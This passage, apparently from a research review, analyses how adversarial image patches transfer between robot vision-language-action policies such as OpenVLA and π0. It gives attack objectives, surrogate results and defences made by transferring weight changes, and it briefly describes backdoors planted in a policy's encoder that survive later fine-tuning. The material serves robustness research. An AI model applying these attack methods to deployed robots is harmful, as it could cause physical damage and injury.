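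They also found that, as training continued, π0 forgot almost nothing on ordinary LIBERO scenes but did much worse on altered ones. On *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters details such as lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting position, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points in the Spatial suite, 48 in Object, 42 in Goal and 16 in Long. This matters for attacks because two versions of a policy can behave alike on ordinary images and react very differently to altered ones. Simple predictors could still recover the positions of the hand and the object from π0's internal values in the altered scenes, but predictors fitted to ordinary scenes usually failed there. Much of the information was still present, but in a form that the policy may no longer have been able to use.

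Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT by giving both the same 50 images from each LIBERO suite. The cosine similarity of their average internal values was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on different suites were more similar to each other, at 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer. Changing the action head seems to alter the backbone more than changing the suite does, and mostly near the output.

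A high cosine can still hide differences between models, though. Suppose both models' values share a part of length 10, and each also has a part of length 1 that points in a direction unrelated to the other's. The cosine is 100/101, or 0.990, despite the unrelated parts, and an attack could act entirely on those parts.

OpenVLA also depends on seeing the robot arm much more than OpenVLA-OFT does. When Shi and colleagues painted over the whole arm in the image with the background colour, average success fell from 69.5% to 0.1% for OpenVLA, from 96.2% to 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 86.6% to 30.4% for π0.5. Two policies with a shared origin and similar internal values therefore don't necessarily rely on the same visual cues.

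### The path from a patch to a movement

A patch has to disturb each stage of a policy in a way that the next stage responds to. For a small change Δx in the image, the change in the action is approximately

Δa ≈ J_head · J_backbone · J_encoder · Δx.

Each J is a table of sensitivities, where each entry gives the change in one output number for a small change in one input number. The encoder term here includes the projector. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the last link of this chain. They relate the change in the action to the change in the action expert's final internal values, and optimise a patch to make the internal change large.

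If s is the most that a stage can stretch any small change, then

‖Δa‖ ≤ s_head · s_backbone · s_encoder · ‖Δx‖.

Suppose the patch changes the image by 10, and the stretch factors are 0.5 for the encoder, 2 for the backbone and 0.1 for the action head. The action can change by at most 10 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1. If the head were less sensitive, with a factor of 0.02, the limit would be 0.2.

As with gradients, direction matters as well as size, so a victim can have the same stretch factors as the surrogate and still be unaffected by the patch. The formula is only a guide to what happens at each stage, because visible patches make large changes.

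Robot training can stop a patch from transferring by changing the encoder or backbone. The patch may no longer shift the features as it did in the ancestor model, or later stages may no longer respond to that shift. But these changes could also make the policy more sensitive to shifts in the same directions.

A second camera or joint sensors add terms to the sum:

Δa ≈ J_1 · Δx_1 + J_2 · Δx_2 + J_q · Δq,

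where x_1 and x_2 are the two camera images, q is the sensor reading, and each J now covers the whole path from one input to the action. If only the first camera sees the patch, the other two terms are zero at first. The first term remains, so an unaffected camera doesn't cancel the attack. It helps only if training has made the policy rely less on the first camera. In the design that Dalal and colleagues used, sensor readings reach the action head by a separate path, so a patch can't corrupt them directly. They tell the policy where its arm is, but they don't tell it where the cup is.

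The instruction offers little protection either. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5 from using the instruction while it generated actions, average success on LIBERO fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. When they blocked the images instead, success fell to 1.0%. OpenVLA still succeeded 23.4% of the time without direct access to the images at that stage, but failed completely without the text prompt. Some of the visual information had evidently moved into the positions occupied by the prompt, so a disturbance in the image can also reach OpenVLA's actions through those positions.

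Policies also differ in the scale of their actions. OpenVLA's bins depend on the range of movements in its training data, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains. If a movement value ranges from −1 to 1 in one dataset and from −0.2 to 0.2 in another, an error of ten bins moves the hand five times as far with the first dataset's scale. The same token may therefore move one robot's hand far to the left and another's only slightly. This difference can defeat an attack that aims for a particular movement, but an attack that only has to disrupt the task may still succeed.

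The action head can amplify a disturbance or reduce it. Grant and colleagues replaced the values at one layer with close approximations and ran the rest of the policy on them. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% for every layer except the last, while OpenVLA-OFT's averaged 80.1%, compared with 95.4% without the replacement. The researchers suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's actions into the wrong bins. Shifting an action by one bin changes the movement by only 0.4% of its range, so the errors must either shift actions by many bins or build up from one token to the next. The approximations were not adversarial, but the result suggests that OpenVLA's older action head is more fragile.

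### When feedback corrects an error and when it compounds it

A simple model of closed-loop feedback is

e_next = k · e + d,

where e is the hand's distance from its intended path, d is the error that the patch adds at each step, and k is the share of the existing error that remains after the policy reacts. If d is 1 millimetre and k is 0.8, the error levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 millimetres. If k is 1, the policy corrects nothing and the error reaches 50 millimetres after 50 steps. If k is 1.05, because the policy handles unfamiliar positions badly, it reaches about 209 millimetres.

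The same patch could therefore make one robot miss a cup that another still grasps, even if it disturbs both robots' individual actions equally. A fixed patch may also push the hand the same way at every step, so the errors would not cancel. If the 1-millimetre errors had random signs and k were 1, they would typically add up to only about 7 millimetres after 50 steps.

Policies that carry out several actions per image have fewer chances to correct errors. Pang and colleagues ran π0.5 with a new image every five steps, so an error could grow for five steps before a new image showed its effect. The new image may still contain the patch. In that case, joint sensors can help the policy detect where its hand has gone, if it has learned to use them this way.

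Errors can compound over a long task even without an attack. Dalal and colleagues tested a conventionally trained policy on chains of five instructions in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark. It completed the first instruction in 98.3% of runs and all five in 73.1%. If the instructions had been equally difficult and independent of one another, it would have completed all five in about 91.8% of runs. But its success rate fell along the chain, and only 91.4% of the runs that reached the fifth instruction completed it. One likely reason is that each movement left the arm or objects in slightly unfamiliar positions.

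Some policies barely use feedback about where objects are. Dalal and colleagues swapped the positions of objects in LIBERO scenes, and most policies failed almost every time because they repeated movements from training. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0% of these runs. A policy that repeats a memorised movement might still succeed when a patch only hides an object's position, but it can't recover once a patch has pushed the arm off course. Whether a policy completes a task under attack therefore depends partly on how it recovers, and similar features or a common ancestor don't determine that.

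### Predictions for four pairs of policies

Each explanation must be stated precisely before an experiment can contradict it. Here, the gradient account is that transfer depends on how closely the policies' gradients point in the same direction. Under the feature account, attacks transfer because the policies learn the same brittle patterns from the same robot demonstrations. Under the representation account, transfer depends on whether the policies' internal values respond similarly to the patch, whatever the source of that similarity. Under the component account, policies inherit the weaknesses of a shared pretrained encoder or backbone, as long as robot training leaves those weaknesses intact.

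In the table, "strong" means that an optimised patch reduces the victim's success far more than a random patch does. "Weak" means that the two patches have similar effects. The predictions concern attacks that only need to make the robot fail.

| Pair of policies | Gradients | Features from robot data | Representations | Common components | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ancestor, different robot data | Strong if training preserved alignment | Weak | Strong if drift is small | Strong | Yes |
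| Different ancestors, same robot data | Weak unless gradients align by chance or through the data | Strong | Strong only if the models have converged | Weak, apart from shared encoders | Yes |
| Same ancestor, different action heads | Weaker than with the same head | Strong | Strong if the attack targets early layers | Strong | Partly |
| Same policy family, different bodies | Weak if the actions differ greatly | Weak if the robots look different | Strong if the visual features still respond alike | Strong | Yes |

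The explanations' predictions differ most clearly for the first two pairs. Versions of one policy fine-tuned on different LIBERO suites share a base model but differ in their most recent training data. The strict feature account predicts little transfer between them, while the component account predicts a lot. The representation account also predicts strong transfer, because Grant and colleagues found high similarities between such versions of OpenVLA-OFT. For policies such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0, fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, the feature account predicts a lot of transfer and the component account predicts little.

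Neither pair fully separates the feature account from the component account. The LIBERO suites look alike, and versions of OpenVLA-OFT also share their earlier robot training, so a broader feature account could explain transfer between them. If the images used to pretrain their common ancestor also count as shared data, the feature account makes the same prediction as the component account. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both use SigLIP, so if a patch transfers between them, researchers need to check whether it mainly disturbs the SigLIP features before attributing the transfer to the robot data. A victim built on a video model without SigLIP would be a better test.

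OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are the obvious pair for comparing action heads. The gradient passes through the action head, so replacing the head can change the gradient's direction even if the encoder stays the same. Under the gradient account, a patch computed from OpenVLA's action errors should transfer less well to OpenVLA-OFT than a patch computed on a policy with the same head as OpenVLA-OFT. The change of head should matter less for a patch that disrupts the encoder. The two models also differ in how the backbone processes the prompt and actions, so a difference in transfer would not come from the head alone.

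A patch may transfer poorly because the victim does not share the weakness it exploits, or because the victim's action head makes it hard to attack at all. A white-box attack on the victim can distinguish these cases. If it works, the victim has weaknesses that the transferred patch failed to exploit. If it also fails, we can infer little from the poor transfer about whether the models share features.

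Changing the robot's body changes both the policy's visual input and the meaning of its outputs. Dalal and colleagues trained the same policy design on a single-arm robot, whose actions have 7 numbers, and on a two-armed robot, whose actions have 14. The component account predicts that a patch that ruins the encoder's output will harm both policies. The feature account predicts less transfer, because each policy may have learned to detect its own robot's arm. All four accounts predict poor transfer for an attack designed to cause one particular movement, because the two robots use different numbers for the same movement.

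Anchoring would allow a cleaner experiment than any of these pairs. Researchers could fine-tune two policies from the same ancestor with the same demonstrations and action head, penalise drift from the ancestor in only one, and then test both with an adversarial patch computed on the ancestor. If policies inherit the weakness through the ancestor's representations, the patch should harm the anchored policy more, even though Dalal and colleagues found that anchoring makes policies more robust to ordinary changes in a scene. The strict feature account predicts no such difference, since both policies learned from the same robot data.

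## Attacks computed on the public model a robot policy was built from

Pang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a robot policy inherits weaknesses from the public model it was built from. If the component account is right, patches computed only on the public model should transfer to the policies built from it. Under the strict feature account, those patches should do no more harm than random noise, because the public model was not trained on the robot demonstrations.

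### Perception and grounding

Pang and colleagues argue that, to choose the right action, a policy needs two abilities of the public model it was built from. Visual perception describes what is in the scene, whatever the instruction. Grounding finds the things the instruction names, such as the bowl to pick up, its colour and the plate beside it. They designed one attack against each ability and a third that combines the two.

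The perception attack targets the projector's output for each of the image's 256 squares. It tries to ensure that the output for each clean square is no longer most similar to the output at the same position in the patched image, and that the similarity at that position is low. The first can happen without the second. If a clean square's output has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with every output from the patched image, the same position no longer stands out as the best match, but all the patched outputs still resemble the original. The attack's objective includes all 256 squares, but the patch covers only 5% of the image, so it also has to change the outputs for squares it doesn't cover.

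A language model has a direction in its internal space for every word it can produce, and the grounding attack relies on these directions. In the middle layers, the values for an image square that shows a bowl point partly along the direction for "bowl". The attack reduces how far the values point along the directions for the object, attribute and spatial relation that matter in each task. Prismatic-7B, the ancestor of OpenVLA and UniVLA, processes the image before the instruction, so the values for the squares can't depend on the instruction. The instruction only determines which words the attack targets. The attack therefore removes visual evidence about the named objects, but it doesn't directly disrupt the step that connects the instruction to them.

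For comparison, Pang and colleagues adapted two older attacks to use only the ancestor model. One is from Lu and colleagues. The other, from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), disrupts the vision encoder's output and its match with the instruction. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, with all the optimised patches computed on Prismatic-7B.

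| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Encoder attack of Xu and colleagues | 46.20% | 59.10% |
| Attack of Lu and colleagues | 41.50% | 55.85% |
| Grounding attack | 41.40% | 56.50% |
| Perception attack | 35.50% | 48.05% |
| Perception and grounding combined | 33.20% | 45.95% |

Random noise alone causes more than half of the total loss on both policies, so only the remaining 15.8 points for OpenVLA and 21.6 points for UniVLA are evidence that the policies inherit weaknesses from the public model. These gaps are far too large to be chance and contradict the strict feature account.

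Most of the extra harm comes from the perception attack, which by itself lowered success by 13.5 points more than the random patch did on OpenVLA and 19.5 points more on UniVLA. Adding the grounding attack lowered success by only about 2 more points on each. On the Spatial suite, a version of the combined patch suppressed the named concepts more strongly, but OpenVLA succeeded more often against it (42.8%) than against the standard version (39.0%). The evidence that the policies inherited the public model's perception is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they inherited its grounding.

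### Which tasks suffer most

On OpenVLA, the gap between the random and the combined patch was 27.2 points in the Spatial suite, 13.8 in both Object and Goal, and 8.3 in Long. Pang and colleagues explain that Spatial tasks depend on locating the right object precisely, while long tasks fail for many other reasons, so a perception attack causes few additional failures.

UniVLA's results support only half of this explanation. Its gap was also large in Spatial (29.6 points), but it was largest in Long (30.6). OpenVLA's gap in Long was probably small because it completed only 21.5% of long tasks even with a random patch. The optimised patch removed 39% of those successes, almost as large a share as in Spatial (41%). Long tasks may be more vulnerable than OpenVLA's small gap suggests, as we would expect if errors build up over many steps.

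### How much of the weakness comes from the ancestor

The attacker does not need images from the victim's own tasks. When Pang and colleagues computed the combined patch on real photographs from BridgeData V2, OpenVLA succeeded 32.90% of the time and UniVLA 46.85%, nearly the same as with a patch computed on LIBERO images. The grounding attack worked better with the real photographs, partly because there were more of them. A sample of photographs no larger than the LIBERO set still did slightly better, perhaps because it covered more kinds of scene.

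They also checked whether the patch disturbed OpenVLA's internal values by comparing them for clean and patched versions of the same image. The optimised patch made the two sets of values less similar than random noise did at every stage they measured. The similarity rose between the projector and the first layer of the language model, where the undamaged squares diluted the disturbance, and then fell as the disturbance spread through the deeper layers. A patch computed on the public model therefore changes OpenVLA's internal representation, as the representation account requires.

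A robot policy seems to inherit only some of the weaknesses of the public model it was built from, though. When Xu and colleagues computed their encoder attack on OpenVLA's own encoder, OpenVLA failed every task, whereas it succeeded 53.3% of the time with random noise. When Pang and colleagues computed the adapted attack on the encoder of Prismatic, the public model behind OpenVLA, the success rate was 46.20%, less than 3 points below the rate with their random patch. The comparison is rough because the groups used different set-ups. In addition, part of the attack disrupts the match between image and instruction, and according to Pang and colleagues, Prismatic barely matches robot images with instructions even without an attack.

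Robot training may also create weaknesses that the public model never had. Xu and colleagues noticed that the patches they computed on robot policies looked somewhat like robot arms, especially those for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that the encoders overfit to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image. If so, a patch computed on Prismatic would not be optimized to exploit this weakness.

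### What three surrogates can separate

Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA with two other surrogates to test whether using the public model OpenVLA was built from makes a difference. The table gives results for the combined patch.

| Surrogate | Vision encoder | Language model | OpenVLA's success | Below the random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 | 33.20% | 15.78 points |
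| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Llama 2 | 43.78% | 5.20 points |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | Gemma | 48.73% | 0.25 points |

The PaliGemma patch serves as an extra control. It is an optimised pattern of the same size but did no more harm than noise, so the other two patches did not succeed merely because optimised patterns are distracting. The LLaVA patch had a small effect, mostly in the Spatial suite, where the gap was 11.4 points. In the other suites the gap was 2.5 to 3.5 points, which could be chance with 500 runs each.

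LLaVA shares OpenVLA's language model but not its encoders, and a patch computed on it transferred much less well than one computed on Prismatic, so a shared language model isn't enough for strong transfer. PaliGemma shares the SigLIP encoder with OpenVLA, but a patch computed on it didn't transfer at all, so sharing SigLIP isn't enough either, at least when the victim also has DINOv2.

Pang and colleagues summarise the ranking by saying that attacks work less well as the surrogate's architecture gets further from OpenVLA's, but the three surrogates differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. LLaVA differs from Prismatic in its encoder, projector, training data and input image size. PaliGemma differs in its language model as well. Prismatic is both the model OpenVLA was built from and the surrogate most similar to it, so the comparison can't show which of these made its attacks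 work best. A separately trained model with the same two encoders and Llama 2 might have worked just as well.

A better experiment would change one component at a time. The Prismatic family is suitable because it includes many models trained with similar recipes but different encoders or language models. Schaeffer and colleagues used it this way to study jailbreak images. Researchers could also retrain Prismatic-7B's exact design from a different projector initialisation to see how much of the transfer depends on the ancestor's own weights.

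### Why the patches failed on π0.5

π0.5 was almost unaffected by patches computed on its ancestor, PaliGemma. With random patches in both of its camera views, it succeeded 94.6% of the time. With the three attacks, success was between 92.2% and 93.9%, depending on the attack and the images used to compute it. The one possible exception is the grounding attack in the Long suite, which lowered success to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for random patches.

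Pang and colleagues suggest that robot training changed PaliGemma's representations too much and that flow matching smooths out disturbances, but they didn't test either explanation separately. Flow matching can't smooth out every disturbance. Xu and colleagues attacked π0, which also uses flow matching, through its own encoder and lowered its average success to 53.9%, compared with 80.6% for random patches.

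A third possibility is that the attack works badly on PaliGemma itself. The PaliGemma patches also failed on OpenVLA, where neither of the other two explanations applies. Pang and colleagues don't report how much the patches disrupted PaliGemma, for example by making it describe images wrongly. If the patches barely affected PaliGemma, their failure on π0.5 would be little evidence about whether π0.5 inherited its weaknesses.

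A patch computed on OpenVLA, which π0.5 was not built from, did more damage. Pang and colleagues used an existing attack called UADA, which pushes OpenVLA's predicted actions as far as possible from the correct ones. The UADA patch lowered π0.5's success to 87.7% with LIBERO images and 82.9% with BridgeData V2 images. The lower figure is nearly 12 points below the random-patch result, though they describe the transfer as weak. The two policies may share weaknesses that come from robot training, or an attack on actions may find more harmful patterns than an attack on PaliGemma's representation.

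These weaknesses are accidents of training, unlike a backdoor, which someone deliberately trains into a model so that it fails when a chosen trigger appears. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that backdoors in a robot policy can survive later fine-tuning on clean data. After such fine-tuning, a backdoored π0.5 succeeded in 90.7% of LIBERO runs without the trigger object and 8.2% with it. An ordinary π0.5 succeeded in 96.3% of runs with the same object in view. The backdoor lasted because they had put it in the vision encoder, projector and language model, which changed 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the action head did. But this fine-tuning started from a finished robot policy. Turning PaliGemma into π0.5 is a much larger step, so the result doesn't show that PaliGemma's accidental weaknesses would survive it.

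### Moving a defence from one policy to another

If two policies have the same weakness, a repair made for one might also protect the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this on OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate fine-tuned version for each LIBERO suite. They took the version for Spatial and gave its vision encoder the adversarial training that Xu and colleagues had proposed, which teaches the encoder to produce nearly the same output for a patched image as for a clean one. They then added the resulting weight change to the encoder of another version:

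protected target = target + (source after adversarial training − source before it).

The target policy didn't train on any adversarial images, and the rest of it stayed the same. The table gives success rates for the Goal and Long policies with encoder-attack patches in both camera views. A fixed attack uses patches computed on the unprotected target, while a recomputed attack uses patches optimised against the protected target.

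| Weight change added | Goal, fixed | Goal, recomputed | Long, fixed | Long, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| From Spatial | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Average of Spatial and Object | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| The same average, lengthened | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Target's own adversarial training | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

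Zhang and colleagues didn't test random patches. In the earlier tests by Xu and colleagues, random patches in both views still left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 94.9% on Goal and 71.9% on Long, so the adversarial pattern causes most of the damage in the first row.

The recomputed attack is the fairer test, because any change to the encoder might make an old patch fail, even if the new encoder is just as easy to attack. Against the recomputed attack, the encoder change taken from Spatial kept 78% of its benefit on Goal but only 42% on Long. The Long policy's own adversarial training lost about as much of its benefit, so the drop isn't specific to protection taken from another policy. With either defense, the policy still failed more than half of the long tasks.

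The borrowed change lowered success on clean images only slightly, from 97.2% to 93.0% on Goal and from 93.2% to 90.2% on Long. But a single borrowed change helped much less on a real robot arm controlled by π0. Printed patches lowered the arm's average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and one borrowed change raised it only to 27.5%. Averaging two borrowed changes and lengthening the result raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% achieved by adversarially training the target itself.

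These results suggest that versions of one policy keep a common weakness after separate fine-tuning, as the component account predicts. They don't show that the weakness came from the public model, because the protection may have countered something the encoder learned during the robot training that all the versions share.

### Why the policies need a common starting point

Adding one model's weight change to another makes sense only if corresponding weights have the same function in both. Suppose a small network gives a weight of 3 to a unit that detects a brittle texture and a weight of 1 to a unit that detects a sturdy shape. Adversarial training lowers the first weight by 2, leaving both at 1. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with weights of 1 and 3, and produces the same outputs as the first network did before that training. Adding the same change to the second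 network makes its weights −1 and 3. The shape now counts against the right answer, and the texture counts as much as before.

Nothing makes separately pretrained networks put their units in the same order. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues took the weight change that taught one CLIP model to read house numbers and applied it to another CLIP model with the same design but different pretraining data. The second model's accuracy fell by 22 points, from 46%. When they first reordered the units to match, the same change raised accuracy by 3.6 points. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) also reports a significant loss from mixing weight changes that start from different pretrained models.

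Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by moving changes only between encoders with the same design and initialisation. They could not have added OpenVLA-OFT's change to π0 this way, even if the two policies had shared a weakness. That the borrowed changes worked also means that the weights of the OpenVLA-OFT encoders still played corresponding roles after fine-tuning on different suites.

The weight changes learned on Spatial and Object were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.094. Each was about 10.6 long, but only about 1.0 of that length lay along the other. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that weight changes for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, which may explain why people can add them without much interference. The overlap here is still far above chance, since two random directions among 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of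 about 0.0001.

The two encoders may have learned related defences despite the low cosine, because different weight changes can have similar effects on a network's output. Either change alone protected the Goal policy, with 87.2% success for the one from Spatial and 80.0% for the one from Object. Their plain average did worse than either because averaging two nearly perpendicular changes gives a shorter one, in this case 7.8 instead of 10.6. Restoring the length to 10.6 without altering the direction raised success under the fixed attack by 18.8 points on Goal and 17.4 on Long. Increasing the length further to 15.7, by adding both changes in full, lowered success to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long.

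### Why protection against one attack may not cover another

A policy can have several weaknesses, and adversarial training repairs those that the training attack exploits. An earlier paper from the same group, *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), showed this with an attack on attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a policy gives to each part of the image when it chooses an action. The patch draws this weight to itself and away from the gripper and the target object. OpenVLA failed every task under this attack, and after adversarial training against the encoder attack, it still succeeded only 3.4% of the time.

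Attention can magnify a local change. The weight on square i, given its score s_i, is

exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over all squares j.

If all 256 squares have the same score, each gets 0.4% of the weight. If a patch raises one square's score by 6, that square gets 61%. The encoder's output for the other 255 squares can stay unchanged, so training an encoder to keep its overall output stable may not prevent this.

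The group's own defence also trains the encoder to keep the policy's attention where it would be on a clean image. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded 83.0% of the time with the full defence, even when the attack was recomputed, but only 12.5% of the time without the attention training.

Transferred protection has the same limits as its source. The next table gives OpenVLA's success rates after Zhang and colleagues added scaled-up averages of the changes learned on Spatial and Object.

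| Source of the borrowed protection | Goal, encoder attack | Goal, attention attack | Long, encoder attack | Long, attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training against the encoder attack | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Training that also stabilises attention | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

In the earlier paper, unprotected OpenVLA with random patches succeeded 58.0% of the time on Goal and 24.4% on Long. Protecting the model against the encoder attack therefore brought its success rate under that attack to about the level seen with random patches, but did almost nothing against the attention attack.

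Pang and colleagues propose keeping a set of adversarial patches for each public model, which developers could use to test and train every policy built from that model. They did not try this as a defence. A policy trained on such a set could still fail under a different kind of attack, so the set would need to include patches from several kinds.

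## Attacks carried from one robot policy to another

Patches computed on a public vision-language model do only moderate harm to the robot policies built from it. An attacker who computes patches on a finished robot policy instead has the advantage that this policy, like the victim, has learned from robot demonstrations. It also outputs actions, so the attacker can optimize the patches directly to cause wrong movements.

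### Attacks on a policy's actions

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, developed UADA and several related attacks on OpenVLA, which picks each number in an action from 256 bins. An attack on an image classifier only has to make the correct label less likely. If the same method pushes OpenVLA into the next bin, the hand still moves almost exactly as it should. UADA therefore pushes the prediction towards the far end of the range by minimising

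loss = ( Σ p_b · b − b_far )²,

where b is a bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, p_b is the probability that the model gives to that bin, and b_far is the end of the scale farther from the correct value. Suppose the correct value is 0.7, so that b_far is 0, and the model is certain of the right answer. The loss is then 0.7², or 0.49. Moving half of the probability to the next bin down lowers the loss only to about 0.487, but moving it to a bin at 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.16. In one test, UADA's average error along one axis was 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary classifier attack.

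This objective ties the attack to OpenVLA's action format. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 don't output probabilities for action bins, so an attacker can't compute the loss on them. The attacker can still compute a patch on OpenVLA and show it to those policies, but the patch may exploit quirks specific to OpenVLA's action head.

The attack transferred completely between versions of OpenVLA, which share the same format. Wang and colleagues computed a UADA patch on the version fine-tuned for the Long suite, targeting the three numbers that set the hand's position. The versions for Spatial, Object and Goal failed in all 1,500 runs with this patch, compared with a 78.5% success rate with random noise. A patch computed on the general OpenVLA model, using real photographs, also reduced success to zero in all four suites, compared with 71.7% for random noise.

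These results count against the strict feature account, which predicts little transfer between versions fine-tuned on different suites. They fit the component account, but as with the borrowed defences, the weakness could have come from the robot training that all the versions share rather than from the public model they were built on.

The effect was small outside the OpenVLA family. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports in its supplement a test of the patches on LLaRA, a separately developed VLA, in the simulated benchmark VIMA. A UADA patch computed on the general OpenVLA model lowered LLaRA's average success from 72.8% to 63.0%. The test had no random-patch control, and visual clutter might explain the whole drop, because noise alone had lowered OpenVLA's success by 13.5 points in the Spatial suite.

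Task failure is a poor measure of how much control an attacker has over a robot. In the targeted version of the attack, Wang and colleagues tried to force one action number at a time to zero. OpenVLA completed its task in less than 1% of runs on average when the number controlled the hand's position, but in 32.4% when it controlled rotation about one particular axis, because many tasks don't need that rotation. A robot can therefore make the movement the attacker chose and still complete its task, or fail at the task without making that movement.

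### Attacks on features

An attack on internal features doesn't depend on the action format. The encoder attack of Xu and colleagues, which they call EDPA, needs only the parameters of the policy's encoders. Besides disrupting the output for the image, it maximises the change in how well the image squares match the words of the instruction:

change in match = average of | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) | over all squares i and words j,

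where p_i and p′_i are the encoder's outputs for square i without and with the patch, and w_j represents word j.

Xu and colleagues use "model-agnostic" to describe their attack method, not the patches it produces. In their main experiments, they computed a new patch on each victim's own encoder. The real transfer test is in an appendix, where they computed the patch on the victim's base model, the version before fine-tuning on LIBERO. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites.

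| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Patch from base model | Patch from own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 70.3% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 53.9% |

The transferred patch lowered OpenVLA's score by 28 points more than random noise did, OpenVLA-OFT's by 15 and π0's by less than 5. The effect on OpenVLA was much larger than when Pang and colleagues computed the same attack on Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model. Although their set-up was different, this suggests that much of the weakness arises when a vision-language model is turned into a robot policy.

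OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use a camera on the robot's wrist as well as the main camera, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. A single printed sticker couldn't do this, because both cameras would see the same pattern from different angles. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 resists best because it was trained on wrist images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT inherited an encoder that had already overfitted to the main camera's view. They did not retrain either policy to test this.

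### From OpenVLA to its descendant

Lu and colleagues designed a patch that disrupts features in several ways. It moves the image's features as far as possible and changes their direction. It draws the attention of the instruction's most influential words to itself, and it makes its own features resemble common command words such as "put" and "left" instead of the actual instruction. While optimising the patch, they also add a tiny perturbation to each image that counteracts the patch. This imitates a slightly robust surrogate, the kind that works best in attacks on image classifiers, without retraining OpenVLA.

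The researchers used two surrogate models. One was OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite, and the other was the general OpenVLA model, which they attacked using real-world images from BridgeData V2. The victim models were one OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites and four models each trained on a single suite. The table compares the researchers' patch with the best of six older attacks on actions, all by Wang and colleagues.

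| Surrogate and attack | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | OpenVLA-OFT, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98.25% | 97.00% |
| Long version, best action attack | 41.25% | 60.75% |
| Long version, Lu and colleagues | 5.75% | 43.50% |
| General model, best action attack | 65.00% | 84.50% |
| General model, Lu and colleagues | 40.25% | 61.50% |

These attacks were between closely related models. Lu and colleagues used no information from the victims, but OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, the general model, and the Long version was fine-tuned from the same model. The drop from 98.25% to 5.75% is therefore no evidence that a patch would work on an unrelated robot policy.

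Patches computed on the general model were less effective against models with a different action head. On OpenVLA's own LIBERO versions, they reduced success to 0% with UADA and to 2.75% with the attack of Lu and colleagues. On the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, which have a new head, the best action attack left success at 84.5%, about the level that Xu and colleagues measured with random patches, while the feature attack left it at 61.5%. This fits the gradient account, which predicts that a new head will weaken action attacks more than feature attacks, though OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in its cameras and training recipe.

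The averages for the separate models don't show the large difference between suites, so the next table gives the success rates for Lu and colleagues' patch in each suite.

| Surrogate | Victim | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long version | All suites | 7% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| Long version | Separate models | 66% | 43% | 62% | 3% |
| General model | All suites | 26% | 53% | 54% | 28% |
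| General model | Separate models | 69% | 74% | 76% | 27% |

The patch computed on the Long version almost disabled every victim trained on Long demonstrations and had much less effect on models trained only on other suites. The same pattern is sharper when UADA targets a single action number. The separate model for Long had a success rate of 3% with a patch computed on the Long version of OpenVLA and 84% with one computed on the general model. For the separate Spatial model, the choice of surrogate made almost no difference (94% and 92%).

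All these policies descend from OpenVLA, so common components can't explain the difference. Learning from the same demonstrations seems to add a great deal to transfer, as the feature account predicts. But the patch computed on the Long version was also optimised on images from Long, so it may just suit those scenes. The model trained on all suites was also easier to attack in most suites, whichever surrogate produced the patch. Researchers could separate these effects by optimising patches on Spatial images with the Long version as the surrogate, and on Long images with the Spatial version.

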